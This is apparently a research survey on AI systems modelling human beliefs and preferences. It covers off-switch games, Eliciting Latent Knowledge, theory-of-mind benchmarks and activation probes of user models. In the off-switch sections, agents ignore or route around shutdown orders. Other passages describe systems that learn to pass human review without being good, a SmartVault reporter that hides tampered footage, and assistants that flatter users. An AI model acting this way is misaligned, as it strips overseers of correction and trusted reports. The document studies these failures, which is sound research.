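In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) looks at a programming error instead. In one of his games, there is a 10% chance that the agent's reward function has a flipped sign. In half of those cases, an action worth −50 to the human looks to the agent as if it were worth 54. The agent then ignores the order to shut down, because nothing it could learn about the human's preferences would make the action look bad. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order fixes the problem in this game, but in a variant the faulty agent takes a route on which nobody can give the order. Carey argues that the theorems are no substitute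 for a working off switch, which is meant for cases where everything else has failed.

The agent also has to model what people know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does, and find that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. For example, the assistant may have seen a backup of the folder that Ana doesn't know about. It can predict that, given what she knows, she would sensibly refuse permission, and that the refusal would be a mistake. Letting the human and the AI communicate a little can even make the AI defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions that guarantee that an assistance-game agent respects shutdown, including that the agent knows what the human has observed.

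A more basic problem is that behaviour alone doesn't show what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists, among the principles of assistance games, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. But behaviour depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes. Ana's behaviour, for example, could mean that she plans flawlessly and wants exactly what she gets, that she wants the opposite and fails every time, or that she wants nothing and acts this way regardless.

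A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because these absurd accounts are among the simplest. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything Ana would do in every situation, so more data can't show which account is right. An agent could therefore predict her perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants. They conclude that designers have to build in assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

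*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that people may have no single utility function for an agent to infer. If some human values can't be measured against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then no such function exists, and an agent that is uncertain about which one people have is wrong to assume they have one.

The case for assistance games would be stronger if agents built this way kept deferring to the user even when experimenters gave them a false picture of the user's competence or left out something the user cared about. It would be much weaker if the agents stopped deferring as soon as they became confident, whether or not they were right.

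### Reasons to leave people out of the model

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge caution about building models of people into artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above human level). They distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a proposal that looks good. They say a human model captures the judging procedure, so an agent that aims at people's approval may stop pursuing what they want.

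Their first concern is the loss of independent audits. Suppose an AGI designs a transit system for a new city, and people review its designs for invented cities before trusting it with the real one. If the AGI knows a lot about transport and little about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it has also modelled the reviewers, a design may look good only because it fits their preferences.

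Suppose half the designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.82. If the system learns what reviewers look for, so that 90% of its bad designs also pass, that probability drops to 0.5, the same as before the review. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

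Even if a system doesn't model people, engineers who keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting it may end up selecting a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only when the engineers revise the system, whereas a system that models people can optimize for their approval every time it runs.

The second concern is bugs. An error that makes a system pursue the wrong goal is worse if the goal refers to people. A flipped sign could make a system that has learned what people value work against those values, while the same error in a puzzle-solver would only make it bad at puzzles. Knowledge of people's blind spots would also help a faulty system hide its activity or manipulate its operators. And if a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten those values to get what they want from it.

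The other two concerns depend on how detailed the model is. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a being "mind crime". Nobody knows how much detail this would take, but an estimate of the probability that Ana will open folder B seems to have far too little. Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also develop internal parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people raises this risk only slightly.

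Kumar and Garrabrant also set out the difficulties with their own proposal. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and explicit specifications usually leave out something that matters. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who wrote them. Systems that model people may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant leave the question open and ask for more practical work on safety methods that don't need human models, such as ways to limit an agent's side effects.

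The audit argument assumes that reviewers can be wrong and that the AI system searches hard enough to find where they are wrong. Researchers could test it by checking approved work against a measure that played no part in training or review, such as how a transit network performs once it is running. The argument would gain support if approved work got worse on that measure as AI systems got better at predicting reviewers, and lose support if the work improved too.

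### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a model of people could make an AI system's answers misleading. In its example, an AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions to forecast what the camera will show. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

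Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. They point out that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to forecast the footage correctly. Engineers would therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

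This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and might report that it is in a robber's bag. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
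|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

All the training cases are like the first two rows, so both reporters score perfectly, and nobody knows which one training would produce. If the labellers ever make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

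The same thing could happen in the office. The report is in folder B, but Ana believes it is in A. An assistant that represents both facts could answer "Where is the report?" with either folder, and if Ana grades the answer before checking, she will give "A" the better grade. The assistant needs to be able to track her false belief in order to repeat it back to her, and that ability is a standard sign of theory of mind.

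Fixes based only on the reporter's answers tend to run into new counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator ignores everything the camera misses. But a reporter could make its answers vary more without being more honest, by using the predictor's hidden state as a source of random numbers and describing an arbitrary world that fits the footage.

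Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the agent's own model. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. Even with flawless feedback, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator if the evaluator would err in some situation outside the training set and the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well within it. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also assumes that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which Christiano and colleagues regard as one of the hardest things to secure.

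The second theorem does not rule out training methods that favour honest agents on other grounds, such as what researchers can read from a network's activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model on several levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator it was trained with.

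Researchers can test which reporter they have by using cases where they know the truth but the people who labelled the training data could not have. Friedl and colleagues suggest using code with bugs too subtle for the engineer who labelled the training examples to notice. A reporter that finds the bugs is acting as a translator, while one that approves the code, as the engineer would have, is acting as a simulator. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to act on a hidden fact, such as the user's gender, and to deny knowing it when asked. Because the researchers planted the fact, they can check whether a method for extracting it works.

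### Models that training supplies anyway

It may no longer be possible to keep language models from modeling people. People wrote most of the text these systems learn from, and what people write depends on what they believe and want, so modeling those beliefs and desires helps a system predict the text. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world.

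Developers can still choose what a system's model of people is for. A system that designs turbines needs to model people less than one that writes advertisements does. Developers can also decide whether to reward a system in training for users' approval, and experiments on sycophancy and manipulation test what happens when they do. People who supervise a system catch more errors if they comment on its reasoning as well as its results, but they also show it more about how they judge.

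This reply assumes that a system can know how to mislead someone and reliably not do it. An assistant would provide evidence for this if it accurately predicted a user's mistaken belief and corrected it, even when agreeing would earn a better rating. Kumar and Garrabrant's case for leaving people out would be much stronger if assistants that predicted users better also flattered or misled them more, and training could not separate the two.

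## Behavioural tests of whether AI systems track what people believe and intend

The simplest way to test whether an assistant can track Ana's belief about her report is to tell it the story and ask where she will look. Psychologists have tested children this way since the 1980s. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Most three-year-olds name the box, while most five-year-olds correctly name the basket.

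The marble has to move while Sally is away so that her belief about where it is becomes false. If Anne had left it alone, a child who knew nothing about beliefs could pass the test by saying where the marble is.

The test is a short story, so researchers can give it to a language model almost unchanged, for example by having the model complete the sentence "Sally will look for the marble in the". But a model can pass for reasons that don't apply to a small child. Its training text may have contained the story and the answer many times, or it may just name the first container in the story. Researchers therefore change the names and objects. They also add control stories in which the right answer is the box, because Sally watches the move or hears about it.

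### Early passes and small alterations

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a model OpenAI released in November 2022 solved 93% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate.

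Tomer Ullman replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made the bag transparent, and the model still predicted that Sam would think it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. Anyone who understands that people form beliefs from what they see would get both the original and the altered versions right, so a system that passes only the original probably isn't using that understanding.

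Kosinski then made his test much harder. The version he published in 2024 had 40 tasks, each with eight stories: one with a false belief, three controls with true beliefs, and a reversed copy of each of these four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight right, which would happen once in 256 attempts by guessing between two answers. The model that had solved 93% of the original tasks solved 20% of these. The newer GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

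*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests, including hints, irony and faux pas. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints but poorly on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing a key fact, such as insulting curtains that the host has just bought. When asked whether the speaker knew, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear. It did well when the researchers asked which was more likely, so its low score came from its tendency to avoid definite answers. Llama 2 scored higher than people on the original faux pas questions, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, regardless of what the story implied.

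### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

Later tests used information that a character missed instead of a marble that was moved. FANToM, a 2023 benchmark, consists of small talk among several people who come and go. Ana might leave a chat to answer the door, miss the news that a friend has adopted a dog, and return while the others are discussing its name. The questions are about what she now believes and what the others think she believes. The model reads the whole conversation, including the part Ana missed, so it has to distinguish what it has read from what she has heard.

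*frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a re-run of a sample of FANToM on more recent models. These models did substantially better than earlier ones but still worse than people, who find the test fairly easy because each conversation stands alone and requires no prior knowledge of the participants.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, presented in 2026, uses a game in place of existing tests, which it criticizes for their narrow scope and lack of interaction. It also points to data leakage, where test material gets into training data, and saturation, where scores are too high to separate good systems from better ones.

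At a workshop in January 2026, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his talk as arguing that the core of theory of mind is carrying what one has learned about an individual from one context to another. For example, an assistant that notices Ana ignoring notifications about files should expect her to miss a calendar alert too. A false-belief story about Sally can't test this, because the story gives her no history and anyone else in her place would also look in the basket.

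### Hearing one side of a story

Users often ask assistants about people the assistants have never observed. Ana might complain that a colleague moved her report to make her look careless, when the colleague was trying to help. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, tests assistants in this situation. The researchers give one simulated character a hidden motive, so the correct answer is known, and let it interact with others, including one who stands in for the user. The stand-in then describes the events to the assistant, which has to infer the motive.

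*AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a study in which researchers tested 12 models and released more than 20,000 examples. The models did much better when they saw the events themselves than when they had only the user's account, and worst when that account was biased. They sometimes endorsed and strengthened an unfounded suspicion. Longer conversations let them ask questions but did not reliably help, because the models tended to stick to what they had already said.

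Some of this loss is unavoidable, since anyone who hears only one side has less evidence. But a listener can take the speaker into account. Suppose one in ten colleagues who move a report is hostile, and Ana would complain about a hostile colleague 90% of the time. If she is secure and would complain about a helpful colleague only 10% of the time, her complaint raises the probability of hostility from 0.1 to 0.5. If she is insecure and would complain about a helpful colleague 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.14. Hearing her repeat the complaint would add very little. The assistant therefore needs a good model of Ana to judge the colleague.

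凤凰网 also reports that the models often needed more detail than people did to reach the right answer. Missing information can't explain this difference. However, the characters in the test are AI agents. The researchers know which motive they assigned, but a person with the same motive might behave differently.

### Reporting a belief and acting on it

Critics of story questions have a more basic objection, which is that a system may correctly state what someone believes but fail to take it into account when it acts. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues argue that we can learn little from such questions about an agent whose task involves changing what somebody believes. They had models bring about a target set of beliefs by moving objects and sending characters into or out of rooms, without talking to anyone. If the target is for Ana to go on believing that the report is in A while her colleague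 knows it is in B, the model has to get Ana out of the room, keep the colleague in, and only then move the report.

Across 600 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though changes in context affected its performance more than theirs. So at least one model from 2025 could use others' beliefs in planning as well as report them. All the models and the human participants were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

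A person's beliefs and wishes are harder to infer in a negotiation, where each side reveals only part of what it wants. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examines negotiations between AI agents whose real priorities the experimenters had set. An agent correctly predicted its partner's stated belief about it 72.5% of the time, but the partner's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Both had read the same conversation, so each could work out what the other would conclude from it, even when that conclusion was wrong. According to the paper, a transcript alone can't show whether agents are tracking each other's hidden priorities or only the conversation.

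Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that manage a user's calendar or negotiate a purchase. The agents often complete the task but accept a poor outcome for the user. A test that counted only completed tasks would treat a meeting booked at a time the user hates as a success.

### Writing down who knows what

Some researchers have tried making a model write down what each person knows before it answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, had one language model convert a story into a structured record. At each step, the record lists the state of the surroundings and what each person observes and does. Beliefs, goals and emotions count as observations that people make about themselves. If someone sees everything, a short marker indicates that their observation is the same as the state. A second model then answers questions using both the story and the record.

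Ana's story would look roughly like this:

| Step | State | Action | Ana observes | Her colleague observes | Ana believes the report is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report in A | Ana files the report | Same as state | Same as state | A |
| 2 | Report in A | Ana leaves | The corridor | Ana's absence and the report in A | A |
| 3 | Report in B | The colleague moves the report | The corridor | Same as state | A |
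| 4 | Report in B | Ana returns | Her desk, but not the folders' contents | Same as state | A |

To answer "Where will Ana look?", the second model only has to read the last cell. But if the first model wrote "same as state" for Ana at step 3, it would record her belief as B, and the second model would reason correctly from a wrong record and give the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 cases in which OpenAI's o1 had written the record and then answered wrongly. About 80% of the errors came from the record and 8% from the reasoning, and the researchers could not assign the rest.

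The record helped in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. The largest average gain was on FANToM, where the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.50. For o1 it rose from 0.415 to 0.623, or about 21 percentage points; the paper's headline figure of 51% is the relative increase. These scores look low because a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question correctly. With about 17 questions per conversation in the sample, a model that answered each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 0.42.

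The model that answers questions best does not always write the most helpful record of who saw what. On ParaToMi, a set of reworded Sally-Anne stories, o1 scored 83.5% by itself and 94.3% with records from o3-mini, which was slightly worse at answering the questions. Records written by o1 itself improved its score less. In a small check, bullet points worked as well as the original computer-readable format, so the benefit seems to come from stating who saw what, not from the layout.

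Zhou and colleagues also used the method to choose actions. An agent drafts a message, a model predicts the next social state, including how the other person may take the message, and the agent then revises its draft. For example, an assistant that drafts "Someone moved your report" could predict that Ana will suspect sabotage, and explain the reason for the move instead. They tested this in simulated social encounters where both sides had private goals, and a judge scored how far the agent achieved its goals from 0 to 10. Predicting one step ahead raised scores by up to 18%, though some combinations of models did no better or did worse.

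Scores improved in both cooperative and competitive encounters, and more in competitive ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been using information about the other side's goals. This information is useful when the two sides want different things, but it doesn't make the agent safer to deal with. The score covers only the agent's own goal, so an agent could raise it by finding a deal that suits both sides or by taking advantage of the other side.

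A written record is also easier to correct. Kim, Islam and Goel, in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, describe SAMI, an agent that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to others with similar interests. In one example, SAMI reads that a student works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and records Seoul as the student's current location. When the student objects, SAMI traces the error to that entry, replaces it and explains the change.

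### Separating physical and mental state

Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, go further and simulate how each possible action would change the scene and the people in it. In their opening example, which resembles Ana's, somebody moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away. A model that tracks only objects predicts that she will go to the cabinet.

They split the state into a physical and a mental part, s = (s_phy, s_ment). An action also has two parts, a physical carrier and a meaning. If the assistant messages Ana, the carrier is the text on her screen, and the meaning could be an explanation or an accusation. The two parts of the next state follow from

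- s′_phy, predicted from s_phy, s_ment and a_phy
- s′_ment, predicted from s_phy, s_ment, a_phy and a_ment

The physical prediction includes the current mental state, because other people's intentions affect what they do next, but not the action's meaning, which has no physical effect by itself.

The MENTIS method uses existing language models without further training. It turns the scene into a state, works out what the person can observe, splits each possible action into its two parts, and simulates the result. It then scores each result on whether the person would plausibly choose that action and whether the action is physically possible and socially appropriate. A fixed rule picks the best.

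The test has 448 decisions, 320 in text, 100 in images and 28 in video. Each asks which of six actions a character will most likely take next. Fei and Zhao ran eight models, five from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, with progressively more structure:

| What the model does | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Sees only the six options | 31.3 |
| Reads the story and answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons in writing first | 74.6 |
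| Takes a majority vote of six such attempts | 77.9 |
| Writes free-form notes on the state first | 80.3 |
| Fills in the physical and mental state | 82.6 |
| Uses the full method | 87.9 |
| Human participants | 98.5 |

All eight models did best with the full method. It helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol most in scenes between people, raising its score from 66.5% with direct answers to 92.9%. Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting human decisions requires modelling minds explicitly.

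That claim is too strong. Removing the mental part of the full method lowered the average score to 75.8%, but removing the physical part lowered it further, to 71.4%. Without its mental part, the full method also did worse than a majority vote of ordinary answers, which keeps no separate record of anyone's mind. Ordinary written reasoning probably already includes much of what the mental record contains. The comparison with six attempts doesn't rule out extra computation as a cause either, because the full method simulates six actions on top of its other stages.

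To locate the errors, Fei and Zhao replaced the output of one stage at a time with the correct answer. They again used GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.7% without corrections. The largest source of error was predicting what would happen next, and correcting the simulated next states added 3.5 points. Correcting the initial state added 2.8, correcting what the person observes added 1.7, and skipping the splitting of actions added 0.7. Correcting everything brought the score to 97.0%. This gain of 6.3 points is less than the sum of the separate gains because an early mistake often causes a later one.

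The stories are invented, and annotators decided which action was correct. The human score of 98.5% shows that people agree with the annotators about what a character would do. It doesn't show how often real people in those situations would do the same, and Jiang and Wang found that kind of evidence to be rare.

One-off stories also fail to capture how the same event affects people differently depending on their past experiences. To address this, *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a system that tracks mental states over time, with some "mental inertia", and reports that the system outperforms both language models and specialized theory-of-mind methods.

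### Writing the user's next message

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) have a model predict what its own user will do after reading its reply, which none of the tests above requires. The model first answers a question. The researchers then add the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the same model writes the user's next message. A second model judges this message, counting it as a genuine follow-up if it refers to or builds on the conversation, but not if it repeats the question, continues the answer or poses a new problem. The researchers call the ability to write a genuine follow-up "interaction awareness".

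The tests covered 11 openly available models. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose with model size from about 41% to 96.8%, but the rate of genuine follow-ups stayed near zero when each model always chose its most likely next word. Five of the eight Qwen models produced none. One model correctly answered a chemistry question and then, writing as the user, repeated the whole question.

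When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's follow-up rate on the mathematics problems rose from zero to 22%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1%. So some models can write a plausible user reply but rarely rank it first, while others almost never produce one in this test.

As a check, Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, which should prompt a user to complain. On the mathematics problems, the follow-up rate rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b, but stayed at zero for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training a small Qwen model to collaborate better also raised its follow-up rate, although the training did not directly reward writing users' messages.

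The measure counts some realistic user replies as failures. For example, a person who has just received a correct answer to a mathematics problem may well move on to the next problem. Writing in the user's role is also an unusual task for a model trained to be an assistant, so the model may do it badly even if it has useful expectations about the user. A more direct test would compare a model's predictions of users' reactions with real users' reactions to the same replies. Still, the results show that a model's accuracy on a task poorly predicts how well it can write the user's side of the conversation.

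### The same answers from different processes

Two assistants could both answer every version of Ana's story correctly, one by keeping track of what she has seen and the other by following a rule that anyone who was out of the room still believes whatever was true when they left. Testers can tell them apart only by including a case where the rule fails, such as Ana watching the folders on her phone from the corridor. The difference may not matter for predicting an assistant's behaviour in familiar situations, where a large and varied set of tests can be enough. But how well past scores predict its behaviour in a new situation depends on which process produced them.

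Low scores are ambiguous too, because a test can miss an ability that a model has. GPT-4's trouble with faux pas came from how it answered, and the Qwen model wrote realistic follow-ups only at a higher temperature. In both cases, changing the test revealed the ability.

Fei and Zhao could examine the process further because their method writes down its intermediate steps. When they replaced a mistaken state with a correct one, the final answers improved, which is evidence that the later stages used the written record. A model that answers directly produces no such record, so researchers have to look for an equivalent in its activations to find out whether it keeps track of Ana's belief.

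## Reading models of the world and of the user from a network's activations

Researchers first studied simpler worlds in which they could check every answer, and only later tried to read an assistant's model of its user. The same methods give results that are harder to interpret when applied to users, because what people write often reveals the information the probe is supposed to find.

### Game boards and maps

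In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a network called Othello-GPT on game transcripts that listed only the squares played. Working out who holds a square from such a transcript requires following every flip since the start of the game. The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Garg (2026), who re-examines several well-known probing studies in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports that the nonlinear Othello-GPT probes were right 88–98% of the time. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, were right 76–79% of the time.

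A year later, Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes did much better when discs were labelled "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc that nobody flips still switches between "mine" and "theirs" each time the turn passes, and a linear probe can't easily convert those labels into "black" and "white". The probes for "black" and "white" had scored poorly partly because of the labels the researchers chose.

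Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama-2 language models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the models' activations. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average location scores 0. With the largest model, the probes reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City.

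### Good predictions without the underlying law

A probe may recover several different descriptions of the same situation from a network, and its success doesn't show which one the network uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and propose a different test. They train the network a little further on a new task whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then look at how it predicts the answers it hasn't seen. A network that has learned the state should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state, and should usually treat them differently if they don't.

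Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton later found laws that explained why and also applied to much else. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

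They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they applied the same procedure to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

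The test is hard because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a planet's path reveals very little about its mass. But that difficulty doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance. The network seems to have learned a collection of local rules that work for orbits and little else.

Tests on Othello showed more clearly what such a network learns instead. Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs, and training on games made all five worse at telling different boards apart in new tasks, though four got better at treating identical boards alike. When they trained a network to output the whole board, its board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The original training had only required the network to predict the next move, and it had recovered "enough of" the board to do that.

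The same could happen with users. Suppose an assistant gives the same short instructions to beginners and to experts in a hurry. Training on good replies then does little to make the network distinguish the two groups, and its activations may encode only something like "keep it short". An observer who read this as "the user is a beginner" would predict the assistant's usual replies correctly, but would predict wrongly when the two groups needed different answers.

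### Role-played users and a dashboard

Portuguese often forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed, so a chatbot's replies can show whether it treats the user as a man or a woman. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a conversation in which ChatGPT used masculine forms, even when the user asked for help choosing formal clothes, and switched to feminine ones once the user mentioned wearing a dress. A record of the user's gender may have changed inside the network, or the network may simply have learned that feminine adjectives tend to follow the word "dress". Viégas and Wattenberg lean towards the first explanation but call the view that language models are only a haphazard collection of statistics "certainly plausible". They argue that if chatbots have models of their users, people should be able to see them, as drivers can see a fuel gauge.

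*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes a working version of this gauge, built on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. It was meant to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers couldn't find suitable real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 generate 13,900. A typical instruction asked for a conversation between an AI assistant and a male user that reflected the user's gender. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text, matching the labels in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It usually couldn't judge education unless the user stated it.

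To read an attribute, the researchers ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at the sentence's last word. They trained a linear probe on these activations for each category and tested it on the 20% of conversations they had held back. These *reading probes* were right 94–98% of the time. *Control probes*, trained on activations at the end of the user's message, were right 91–96% of the time.

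The researchers used the control probes to steer the network. A linear probe defines a direction in the space of activations, for example from "less likely female" to "more likely female". They added a multiple of this direction to the activations in ten of the network's layers while the network wrote its reply. For each attribute, they generated two replies to each of 30 questions by steering towards opposite values, and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to the right value. GPT-4 matched the replies correctly for 93–100% of the questions, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Steering also unexpectedly changed the chatbot's answer to a user in Boston who asked how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

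The dashboard, called TalkTuner, shows the chatbot's current estimate of each attribute and a confidence level next to the conversation. Users can also fix an attribute at a chosen value and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

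The study gives little evidence that the probes can tell real users apart, despite the 78% accuracy. All 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group, and 11 were women. A display that showed "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time.

It does suggest that the dashboard can help predict the chatbot's behaviour, even when the chatbot is wrong about the user. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, although he hadn't mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The researchers saw several such cases. Participants also used the controls to look for bias. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set socioeconomic status to low, and received an eight-day one.

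Most participants wanted to see the user model and be able to change it. Five were uncomfortable that the chatbot was drawing conclusions about them, and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its model of them was correct.

### How much the wording gives away

How strongly an accuracy of 94% for gender supports the existence of a user model depends on how well something much simpler would do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the same comparison in their test for a learned world model, and Garg turns it into a scale with two reference points.

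The *floor* is the best score that a restricted description of the input allows, such as a count of the words and letter sequences in a conversation. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The *headroom* is the gap between them, and a probe's result becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the dashboard's probes, Garg trained a simple classifier on the same invented conversations, using only short word and letter sequences and no language model. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because its true value is unknown.

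| Attribute | Floor (wording alone) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For gender, the reading probe recovers (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92), or about a quarter of the headroom (0.27 in Garg, which uses unrounded figures). The control probe's share is slightly negative because it scored below the wording alone. With so little headroom, a change of one or two points in the gap between probe and floor changes the share a lot, so Garg relies more on the raw comparison, in which every reading probe scores within the floor's margin of error and every control probe scores below the floor.

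This isn't surprising, since the models that invented the conversations were told to make the attribute show. The classifier did equally well when given only the user's side. Some of the cues also came from the style of the model that wrote the text. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2's, its accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the attribute.

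The high accuracies therefore don't show whether Llama-2 has a user model. Probes would score about the same on these conversations whether the network modeled its users in detail or only registered revealing words. The dashboard's designers took the higher accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text, but deeper layers could also make the same verbal cues easier for a linear probe to read. The critique doesn't address the steering results, which are separate evidence.

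The older claims about boards and maps hold up better, at least in some versions. For Othello, Garg's floor uses who placed a disc on each square and when, but ignores all flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For places, the floor uses only the spelling of the name, which can be surprisingly informative because some names include a state and others are recognizably from one part of the world.

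| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Places worldwide, largest Llama-2 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
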